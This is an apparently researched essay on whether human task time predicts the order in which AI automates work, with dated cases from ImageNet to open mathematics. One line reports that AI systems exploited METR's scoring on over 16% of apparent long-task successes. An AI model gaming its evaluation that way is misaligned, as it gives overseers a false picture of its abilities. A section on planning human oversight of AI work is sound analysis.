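# Does human effort per task predict the order in which AI automates work?

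## What it means to predict the order of automation

Forecasts of automation predict which kinds of work machines will take over, and when. Dates are hard to forecast, so much of the literature predicts only an order. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed work on the subject up to 2023 and found that only surveys of AI experts predicted years. The other methods rated how open tasks or occupations were to automation relative to one another, and their ratings barely agreed. Among the measures built specifically for AI, the most strongly correlated pair shared 8% of their variance, and the other pairs had no correlation.

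AI researchers have proposed much simpler rules, some only one sentence long. The most intuitive is that AI automates tasks in order of human effort, meaning how much work they take a competent person, with quick tasks first and slow ones later. Testing such a rule requires deciding what counts as a task, what counts as automating it, and how to score a predicted order against the real one.

### Tasks, jobs and the word "automated"

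The economist David Autor, whom Epoch AI quotes, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Examples include moving a box, doing a calculation and resolving a discrepancy in an account. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one worker. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models firms as grouping steps into tasks, and tasks into jobs. In this model, narrower jobs save on wages but take more coordination. Employers therefore partly choose the boundaries of tasks and jobs, and can redraw them once a machine does some of the steps.

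Estimates of how much work is at high risk of automation depend heavily on whether researchers rate tasks or whole jobs. In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations and put about half of US employment at high risk. Arntz and colleagues reworked those ratings at the level of tasks in 2016 and found a high-risk share of 9% across the rich countries of the OECD. Translation shows why the choice matters, because AI has automated only some of what translators do. After Google introduced AI translation in 2016 and 2017, the value of online translators' transactions fell by about 30% in the affected language pairs, relative to other pairs, according to a 2023 study in Epoch AI's review. Demand for "transcreation", a less routine part of the same trade, did not fall over that period.

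Even for a single task, people who say that AI automated it may mean any of three things:

- An AI system passed a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule.
- An AI system did the task about as well as a skilled person in a fair test, with comparable instructions, tools and information. The year this first happened is the task's capability date.
- AI does a large share of the task in ordinary work. The year this began is the task's use date.

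A benchmark pass is weak evidence of the other two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes how its test tasks differ from real ones. Real tasks are rarely scored automatically, and they often involve other people or agents, limited resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability, features the test tasks mostly lack.

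Fair tests are hard to arrange. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions as the AI, but they know much less about the project than someone who does the work as a job. METR therefore warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. On changes to METR's own code, outside engineers took many times longer than METR's employees. A test can also make the AI look more capable than it would be on the job. In a study of text-based work tasks, reported by MIT Sloan, the researchers gave the AI all the information each task needed. One of them, Mertens, cautioned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms could or should automate today.

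The gap between capability date and use date can be long. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, and Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years before the public paid them much attention. Cost is one reason. In a working paper on computer vision, also covered by MIT Sloan, Thompson, Svanberg and colleagues estimated that about three in four jobs could stay as they are for now because the systems would be too hard or too expensive to build. The delay varies by task, so the order of capability dates may differ from the order of use dates, and a predictor may get one right and the other wrong.

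Helping workers with a task is different from automating it. In one 2023 study, an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 14%, but the agents still did most of the work, so this result does not give customer support a use date.

### Four predictors

Thinking time is how long a person must think before giving one answer or making one decision. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng proposed that AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Task length is the working time a skilled person needs to finish all the steps of a task, and METR treats longer tasks as harder for AI. Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can tell a right result from a wrong one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and Andrej Karpathy,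 in *Verifiability*, both expect AI to master easily checked tasks first. Data availability is how many usable examples of the task, or of its outcomes, exist for training. Under this rule, AI automates well-recorded tasks first.

Thinking time and task length are both measures of human effort, and people often confuse them, but they can predict opposite orders of automation. Suppose a Go professional spends twenty minutes choosing one difficult move, while a clerk spends four hours filing 1,440 invoices, with only ten seconds of thought for each. By thinking time, AI should automate the filing first, but by task length it should automate the Go move first, since twenty minutes is less than four hours. A prediction that AI will automate quick tasks first therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

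### Scoring a predicted order

Concordance is the share of task pairs that a predictor puts in the order in which AI automated them. In an invented example, AI learns first to tag a photo, then to transcribe a phone call, then to draft a letter, and finally to audit a set of accounts. A person needs two seconds to tag the photo, ten minutes to draft the letter, thirty minutes to transcribe the call and three days to audit the accounts. Task length therefore predicts the order photo, letter, transcript, audit.

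Four tasks make six pairs. The predictor gets five of them right and puts only the letter and the transcript the wrong way round, so its concordance is 5/6, or 0.83. Statisticians more often report Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones before dividing:

$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} = 0.67$$

When there are no ties, τ equals twice the concordance minus one. Random guessing gives an average concordance of 0.5 and an average τ of 0. A predictor that gets the order exactly backwards has a concordance of 0 and a τ of −1, but reversing its predictions would give the correct order.

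A score of 0.83 on four tasks is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders get at least five of the six pairs right, so a random guess does this well one time in six. With twenty tasks there are 190 pairs, and a random guess would almost never score 0.83 if the tasks were independent. But if one advance in image recognition lets AI do six visual tasks, those six are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. METR's data have a similar problem, because its 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of related tasks, and its analysts give large families less weight.

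The score also depends on how widely the tasks vary in length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that task length predicts difficulty for AI well across the whole set of tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the relationship is nearly flat, so a 25-minute software task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Task length would therefore have a very high concordance on a list that mixes five-second and ten-hour tasks, but for the same AI systems it would probably score not far above chance on a list of 2- to 30-minute tasks.

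*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared difficulty for AI with human completion time on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.42. If that is the Spearman coefficient and the data are roughly bell-shaped, the task that takes humans longer would be the harder one for AI in about 64 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The paper measured difficulty rather than dates. Difficulty for AI is a reasonable stand-in for the order of capability dates but a poor one for the order of use dates.

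### Predictors that overlap

Long tasks tend to be harder to check than short ones, and fewer recorded examples of them exist. There are vast numbers of labelled photographs, but far fewer complete records of someone running a two-year research project. If AI automates photo tagging before research management, that order fits predictions based on task length, verifiability or data availability, so we can't use the pair to determine which of them matters. A predictor can therefore reach a high concordance over many such pairs without itself influencing the order of automation.

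A pair of tasks is evidence for one predictor over another only if the two predictors disagree about which task AI will do well first. Wei's examples are building a website like Instagram and proposing a new diet. The website takes a team of engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works (though not whether it is secure). Someone can propose a diet in seconds, but testing it takes years. AI should do well at proposing diets before building such websites if task length predicts the order, and the reverse if verifiability does.

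Another approach is to hold one predictor fixed and see whether anything else still matters. The 2025 METR paper did a version of this by scoring tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", with one point for each feature such as unclear feedback, a scarce resource or coordination in real time. On the main set of software tasks, each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the AI to guess a hidden function with as few probes as possible. So something besides length affected success. Poor verifiability was probably part of it, but the messiness score combines too many features to show how large a part. The tasks also covered a narrow range of messiness. None scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

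Small samples make this kind of separation difficult. In a March research note, METR (2026) points out that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, so its estimates depend heavily on which types of task are common at a given length. As a result, it says, its time horizons (the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time) are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If most of the ten-hour tasks in a test are also messy, the data cannot show whether the AI failed because of the length or the messiness.

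### Tasks chosen with hindsight

People usually list automated tasks after the fact, and the rule they have in mind affects which tasks they remember to include. One example is Moravec's paradox, the saying that what is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. AI as Normal Technology argues that the saying seems to hold because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. People rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

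Leaving out tasks that seem boring can make Moravec's paradox appear where there is no underlying pattern. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for AI. But if we drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, Moravec's paradox holds without exception in the rest, because every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

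The choice of benchmarks can make task length look more predictive than it is. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's method beyond software, but its main analysis left out some benchmarks because success on them depended too little on task length. A benchmark was excluded if, for more than half of the AI models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This is sensible for computing time horizons, which mean little where length hardly affects success. But the remaining benchmarks aren't evidence that length matters everywhere, since those where it mattered little were removed.

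The problem is more serious for verifiability. Wei supports his rule by observing that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that a benchmark without clear, fast and reliable scoring would struggle to become popular. Hard-to-check tasks therefore hardly appear in the record, so it cannot show that they are automated later. The rule may well be right, but this evidence is a weak test of it.

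One partial remedy is to draw tasks from a source compiled without AI in mind, such as O*NET, the US database of what workers in each occupation do, and to include the tasks that AI still cannot do. Another is to give a rule more credit for predicting what happened after it was published. Ng wrote in November 2016, before most of the advances that could test his rule, whereas Wei and Karpathy wrote in 2025, when AI was already clearly strong in mathematics and code. Karpathy also suggests that in the 1980s the best predictor would have been whether a programmer could spell out the steps of the task. If he is right, even a rule that fits the past decade perfectly may fail once training methods change.

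### Planning who checks the AI

An oversight task is work done to check, correct, approve or stop what an AI system does. Organisations that use AI have to decide early which of these tasks to staff with people, because experienced reviewers take years to train. A predicted order of automation is useful even without dates, because a manager who knows which checks will need people longest can train newcomers for those and avoid building a department around a check that software is about to take over.

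The choice of predictor affects which work a company plans to hand to AI first. For example, a company whose AI agents write software might have one person approve individual commands, which takes a few seconds each, and another review finished changes, which takes an hour each. Both measures of human effort suggest that AI will take over the approvals first. Verifiability may suggest the opposite order if good tests expose a bad change within minutes but a bad approval goes unnoticed until something breaks. A company that relies on the wrong predictor could remove people from the check that still needs them, which would be worse than paying a few unnecessary salaries.

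Capability dates alone would also mislead such a company. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) observes that some tasks are not worth automating until success rates reach 98% or more, especially tasks that demand reliability and are hard to verify. Many oversight tasks fit that description. METR adds that an AI system with twice the time horizon will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each human intervention will take more labour. The number of interventions could therefore fall by half while the total labour they require stays nearly the same.

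## What AI automated between 2015 and 2026

To compare the four predictors, we need a list of tasks and the dates AI automated them, with the dates set independently of the predictors. The fourteen tasks below range from putting away a cup, which takes a person seconds, to solving an open mathematical problem, which can take years. We picked the tasks by hand, so hindsight may have biased the selection, but the list includes tasks that AI still can't do.

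Use dates are rougher than capability dates, because hardly anyone counts what share of the world's translating or transcribing a machine does.

### Photographs and Go

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported that a program had an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong, and the best program of 2014 had already beaten that rate. The two annotators averaged about a minute per image, though some images took moments and some dog breeds took several minutes.

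The gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is well within the sampling error of a 1,500-image test. The labels are also doubtful. The organisers estimated that 0.3% were wrong, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at about 12% after a recheck of a companion set of ImageNet photographs. Still, He's team had cut its error rate to 3.57% by the end of 2015, so the date is unlikely to be off by much more than a year.

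Google Photos had applied 2 trillion labels by May 2016, a year after its launch (Sabharwal, 2016, *Google Photos*). At two seconds a label, one person would need about 127,000 years of unbroken work to do the same, so AI was mostly labelling photographs that nobody would otherwise have labelled.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player 3–0 in May 2017. Any of these years could serve as the capability date, but 2016 is the usual choice because Lee was among the strongest players in history. In the 2016 match, each player had two hours plus overtime for roughly 90 to 140 moves, or about a minute a move, though Lee spent more than ten minutes on one move.

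Tournament rules ban AI from professional matches, so the use date for Go refers to its use in study. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date heavy use to 2017, when the public got free access to a program far stronger than any professional. Across the 749,190 professional moves they scored, the average move before the release lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's move. After the release, that loss shrank by about 30%. Professionals now train with such programs daily, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

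### Speech and translation

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system got 5.9% of words wrong on recorded phone calls, the same as professional transcribers. An IBM team then found that more careful transcribers got only 5.1% wrong, a rate Microsoft reached in 2017. More importantly, the calls were unusually easy to transcribe. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* and found average error rates of 19% for white Americans and 35% for Black Americans. The capability date for everyday speech is therefore later than 2016, perhaps by several years. The use date is 2017, when YouTube announced that it had put automatic captions on a billion videos. Transcribing a recording takes a person about four times its length.

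The first strong result for translation came from Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual raters rated Microsoft's translations as highly as professional ones, but they judged one sentence at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed raters whole documents, and the raters preferred the human translations. So 2018 is the date for translating sentences but too early for documents, which take a professional about an hour a page.

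People began using AI translation before it matched human translators. Online translators' transactions began to fall when Google introduced its AI translation in 2016 and 2017, so translation's use date is slightly earlier than its capability date. Many customers evidently found a free, instant and slightly worse translation good enough.

### Medical scans and proteins

The date we assign to "reading a medical scan" depends on which task we pick. In 2016 a Google system detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs about as well as ophthalmologists. For screening mammograms, which take a radiologist a minute or two, the date is 2020, when *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* reported that a Google system outperformed all six radiologists in a reader study. The study used old scans, and critics objected that Google had not released the code needed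 to repeat it.

AI still does not read most scans alone. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, first reported in 2023, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Because AI only helped with the task, the use date stays at "not yet".

Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The system it describes, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind prediction contest in late 2020, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Google DeepMind published about 350,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Structural biologists dispute that predicting a structure amounts to determining it. Terwilliger,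 Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found that even confident predictions sometimes disagree with experimental data, and they recommend treating predictions as hypotheses. AI had therefore automated this task by 2020 or 2021 only for researchers who need a good model of the protein rather than experimental proof.

### Text, code and mathematics

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave professionals 20- to 30-minute writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and graders scored their work 18% higher. The study tested people using AI rather than AI alone, but about two-thirds of this group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first draft unedited, so 2023 is a fair date for when AI became able to do these tasks. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated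 in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that AI had helped write up to 24% of corporate press releases by late 2024.

AI began writing short programs at about the same time. In 2022 Li, Choi and colleagues reported in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that their system ranked around the middle of the field in simulated programming contests, where a problem takes a person roughly half an hour. The system generated huge numbers of programs and discarded nearly all of them, and the middle of the field includes many students. A stricter standard would put the date at 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model reached about the 89th percentile. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, with engineers reviewing it.

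AI reached gold-medal standard in competition mathematics in July 2025, when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours for three problems. A year earlier, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard but needed up to three days for some problems. Hardly anyone solves olympiad problems as a job, so a use date of "not yet" means little here.

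#### A software change that takes a day

This date is harder to fix. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at well over eight hours. The first figure was about 14.5 hours, and METR later corrected it to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). There are good reasons to be wary of both numbers:

- METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, and it estimated the rest. The forecaster behind *I underestimated AI capabilities again* declines to take the 12 hours literally for this reason.
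- On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, Metavert reports, because the AI had exploited the scoring.
- A time horizon is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third.

The figure is lower for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the research tasks that OpenAI staff assign them. In October 2026 they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training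 runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

I would put the capability date at 2026 for self-contained, well-specified changes, and later for changes that depend on knowing a project well. 

Use is growing fast from a low base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The study counted these tasks whether or not the agents finished them, so the use date remains "not yet", except possibly at AI companies.

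#### Open mathematical problems

In late 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5's first contributions to research as curated illustrations and warned that the model sometimes produced plausible but false proofs. It has since published results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It also reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, so 2026 is a safe date for this capability.

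The human time is a guess because no person has solved these problems. Months to years is probably an underestimate for the famous problems. The use date is "not yet" because the series of striking results so far does not show that AI proves a large share of new theorems.

### Driving, household objects and AI evaluations

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, compared 7.1 million miles of the company's driverless trips with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer injury crashes per mile. The cars drive only in mapped areas and can get advice from remote staff. Within those limits, 2023 is a reasonable capability date for city driving. City driving has no use date because driverless taxis still carry only a small share of city traffic. A typical trip takes a person about 20 minutes, although most decisions along the way take a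 second or less.

A person can put away a cup in seconds and fold a shirt in less than a minute, but no robot has clearly matched people at handling whatever objects a home contains. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest on 50 simulated household chores, the winning team scored 26%, even with partial credit and 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. Robots do better on single chores they have practised, so shirt-folding might already have an automation date if it were counted as a separate task.

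Designing a useful AI evaluation takes people weeks to months, much of it spent discovering that the first design was wrong. Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable labelling guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly as annotators found new edge cases. In an earlier case study on difficult images, trained annotators accepted the AI model GPT-4o's answer about half the time when it disagreed with theirs. The team concluded that people and models label better together than either does alone. GPT-4o is an old model, and labelling is only one part of the job, so "not yet" is less certain here than for household objects.

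### The dates side by side

The tasks appear in order of human time, shortest first.

| Task | Human time | Capability date | Use date | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling household objects | seconds to minutes | not yet | not yet | BEHAVIOR Challenge |
| Classifying a photograph | about 1 minute in the test | 2015 | 2016 | He and colleagues; Sabharwal |
| Choosing a Go move | about 1 minute | 2016 | 2017, for study | Lee Sedol match; Choi and colleagues |
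| Reading a medical scan (mammogram) | 1–2 minutes | 2020 | not yet | McKinney and colleagues; Swedish trial |
| Driving in city traffic | about 20 minutes | 2023 | not yet | Kusano and colleagues |
| Drafting a short business text | 20–30 minutes | 2023 | 2024 | Noy and Zhang; Liang and colleagues |
| Writing a short program | about 30 minutes | 2022 | 2024 | Li and colleagues; Pichai |
| Transcribing speech (10 minutes) | about 40 minutes | 2016 | 2017 | Xiong and colleagues; YouTube |
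| Translating a document (one page) | about 1 hour | 2018 | 2017 | Hassan and colleagues; translators' transactions |
| Solving a competition mathematics problem | about 90 minutes | 2025 | not yet | International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Making a day-long software change | about 8 hours | 2026 | not yet | METR; EconoTimes |
| Designing a useful AI evaluation | weeks to months | not yet | not yet | Volkov and colleagues |
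| Determining a protein's structure | months to years | 2020 | 2021 | Jumper and colleagues; Google DeepMind |
| Proving an open mathematical problem | months to years or more | 2026 | not yet | The Decoder |

### Early and late arrivals

If human time alone set the order, the capability dates would get steadily later down the table. The clearest exceptions are handling household objects, the shortest task, which AI still can't do, and predicting protein structure, one of the longest, which AI could do in 2020, before it could draft a decent memo. Transcription and translation also came early for their length, while driving and reading mammograms came late. Reading a mammogram takes about as long as choosing a Go move, but AI learned to do it four years later. Using retinal photographs instead of mammograms would remove that four-year gap.

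The order in which language models took on tasks from 2022 follows human time much more closely. In 2022 and 2023 they wrote programs and texts that take a person half an hour, in 2025 they solved 90-minute olympiad problems, and in 2026 they made day-long software changes and solved open problems. This pattern rests on only five tasks, and evaluation design is an exception, because it usually takes people less time than an open problem but AI has yet to master it.

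Seven tasks have both a capability date and a use date, and the median lag between the two is one year. This makes adoption look faster than it is, because the median excludes tasks that AI can do but that have no use date yet, such as reading mammograms (six years so far) and city driving (three years so far). Most of the seven also reached users as cheap or free software that required no new machines.

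Even a short lag can leave daily life looking much the same. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes how little changed when computers became able to hold a conversation, long a famous milestone for AI. Lags also differ widely. Business texts and city driving both have a capability date of 2023. A year later, AI was helping to write a large share of press releases, but people still do nearly all the driving.

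## Human thinking time

Andrew Ng published his one-second rule while leading AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, in an article for executives about what AI could do for them. He offered it as a rule of thumb that AI could "probably" automate mental tasks that take a typical person under a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

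People who repeat Ng's rule tend to drop his qualifications. He was describing systems that learn from many examples to turn an input into a simple response, such as a photograph into a tag, and he stressed how much data they need. "Mental" excludes fast physical skills, and "typical person" excludes the snap judgements of experts. He also warned that one-second tasks are usually part of a larger business process, so a company still has to work out how the automated task connects to the rest.

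Ng's rule predicts an order of automation only with the added assumption that tasks needing more thought come later. Ng did not write that AI would fail at slower tasks, and this assumption has proved much less accurate than his rule.

Ng did not seem to think computers would soon manage every quick response either. In *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*, Lashinsky (2017) reports a conversation in which Ng repeated the rule and cited image recognition as something computers already did better than people. But Ng thought it would be a very long time before a computer could conduct an entertaining onstage interview, even though an interviewer often has only a second or two to think of the next question.

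### The argument from slow neurons

Ng's article gives no theory behind the rule. The best-known candidate starts from the slowness of neurons, and Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, set it out in January 2015, when he was a researcher at Google. It concerns artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. The units in one layer all work at once, and each layer works on the output of the layer before, so the number of layers is the number of steps the network takes in sequence. The argument has four premises:

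1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can recognise a face or an object in about 0.1 seconds. Neurons have time to fire only ten times in a row, so the brain must get by with about ten steps in sequence.
3. One layer of an artificial network can do roughly what the brain does in one step, so a large network with ten layers can compute the same answer.
4. Training can find the connection strengths that make the network compute it.

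The number of steps is the time multiplied by the firing rate, so Ng's one second would allow 100 steps, and Sutskever's tenth of a second allows ten.

The first half of the argument is much older. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people carry out complex behaviour in a few hundred milliseconds. The behaviour must therefore fit into fewer than about a hundred steps. According to a University of Hong Kong philosophy page on the "100 step argument", conventional AI programs took far more steps than that. The brain therefore could not be working the way those programs did, and had to be doing many things at once.

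Sutskever took the arithmetic Feldman and Ballard had used to argue about brains and applied it to what machines could learn. In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he called the argument old and said he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s, presumably Feldman and Ballard's. He said it had motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on image recognition, which produced the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. University of Toronto lecture slides credited to Sutskever call the argument the "Deep Learning Hypothesis".

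Sutskever's version is bolder than Ng's rule in one way, because it drops Ng's requirement that a typical person can do the task. If even one person had an uncanny split-second skill, Sutskever would consider that convincing evidence that a large network could do the same.

### Where the argument is weak

The count of ten depends on what counts as a step. The Hong Kong page compares a step to pressing a "print" button, which is one step for the user but a great many for the computer. A single neuron may also do more work between firings than one artificial unit does. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, needed five to eight layers to imitate one simulated cortical neuron. If each of the brain's ten steps takes that many layers to imitate, the ten-layer network needs 50 to 80. Sutskever anticipated this objection and called his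 conclusion a plausible hypothesis rather than scientific fact. I don't think the objection weakens the argument much, because engineers can add layers, and the best ImageNet program had 152 by the end of 2015.

The second premise assumes that thinking starts when the question arrives. A driver who decides in half a second that a pedestrian is about to step out has usually been watching the street for a while, and a chess player's instant reply may come from thinking done on the opponent's time. In such cases, timing from the question leaves out most of the steps.

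Premise three limits how many layers the network needs but puts little limit on their width. Sutskever argues that the network can't need to be exponentially large, since the brain isn't. But the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the network could still have been larger than anyone could afford in 2016. Shallow networks have turned out to be surprisingly capable, though. Sutskever was shocked to learn that two hidden layers are enough to sort a list of numbers, so he trained a small network to do it. In *Non-deep Networks* (2021), Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues used only 12 layers to classify more than 80% of ImageNet pictures correctly, with 1,000 categories and one guess per picture.

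The last premise is the weakest, because nothing about neurons supports it. The brain shows that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that a training procedure will find them, and the brain's own wiring took evolution and a childhood to produce. Sutskever's post gives an example. He tried to train a network on parity, which means saying whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. He succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 digits but never with 31. A network with one hidden layer of 31 units can compute the answer, so training failed only because it didn't find the right settings. His explanation is that training picks up the most obvious correlations first and builds on them, and parity has none to start from.

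Parity shows that being easy to compute and being easy to learn are different properties, and thinking time is at best evidence of the first. It is not a counterexample to Ng's rule, because a person needs more than a second to count the ones in 31 digits, and Sutskever did not rule out that someone else might succeed. He called it a "very fortunate fact" that training works on practical problems, and admitted that nobody can tell in advance whether a network will solve a given one.

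### Photographs and speech

Image recognition fits the rule well. People recognise most everyday objects in a fraction of a second, and recognition was among the first tasks AI mastered. The 2015 ImageNet result went beyond the rule, since many of the pictures took human annotators far longer than a second to label.

Speech transcription is a more useful case because thinking time and task length give different predictions. Transcribing a ten-minute recording takes a person longer than drafting a business email, but people recognise each word almost as soon as they hear it and spend most of the time typing and replaying. If thinking time predicts the order, AI should have automated transcription before drafting. It did so by up to seven years, or fewer if the easy phone calls in the 2016 test don't count.

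Both results were public before Ng's article appeared, so neither case is much of a test of his foresight. They are better evidence for the argument from neurons, which Sutskever says he was relying on before the 2012 contest.

City driving fits less well, because its decisions are mostly that quick but its capability date is as late as 2023. This is partly because thinking time describes one decision and a trip contains many. If a 20-minute trip takes 1,200 decisions and a system gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 30% of trips without a mistake. Not every mistake causes a crash, but a system that is good at one-second decisions can still be unfit to drive in a city.

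### How Go got around the limit

Go players think for about a minute per move, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol eight months before Ng's article appeared. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. One second of human thought was therefore not a strict limit on what AI could do.

AlphaGo contained a network that played somewhat like a person given one second per move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a 13-layer network that proposed moves for a position in a single pass. After training against versions of itself, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. It played at the level of a good amateur, far below Lee.

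The program made up the missing steps by searching. It tried a promising move, then a likely reply, then an answer to that reply, and used its networks to judge the positions it reached. It repeated this many thousands of times before each move and favoured the lines of play that turned out well. Each judgement was fast and shallow, but later ones built on earlier ones, so the search could take far more steps in sequence than the network had layers.

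Self-play then moved some of those steps into the network. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned without any human games. It trained its network to predict the moves that its own search had chosen, so the next search started from better predictions and produced better moves to learn from. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the finished program at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. With only a single pass through its network, it was nearly as strong as the version that beat the European champion in 2015, which rated 3,144 with search.

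None of this helped AI write a memo. Go has exact rules, so a program can play out a move with little computation and determine who wins, but there is no comparable way to play out a paragraph. For several more years, AI still couldn't do the slow thinking required in most other subjects.

### Writing the steps down

Language models got their extra steps by writing. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the number of sequential steps in that pass. But the model reads its own output before producing the next token, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in the transformer, the standard design, long chains of sequential thinking have to pass through the written text.

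When a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens of reasoning, its longest possible chain of sequential steps grows from about $L$ to about $L \times T$. A model with 100 layers that writes 2,000 tokens could take up to 200,000 steps in sequence. A brain working at 100 steps a second would need 33 minutes to do the same. The comparison is loose, since much of the text will be filler or false starts, but it shows roughly how much writing raises the limit.

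Sutskever had expected something like this. In the 2015 interview he told Beyer that a network's power came from its depth, its sequential part, and that models able to do more sequential computation should do even better. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes two stages in the development of written reasoning. In 2022 researchers showed that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train its o1 models to reason at length before answering, trying different strategies and detecting their own mistakes.

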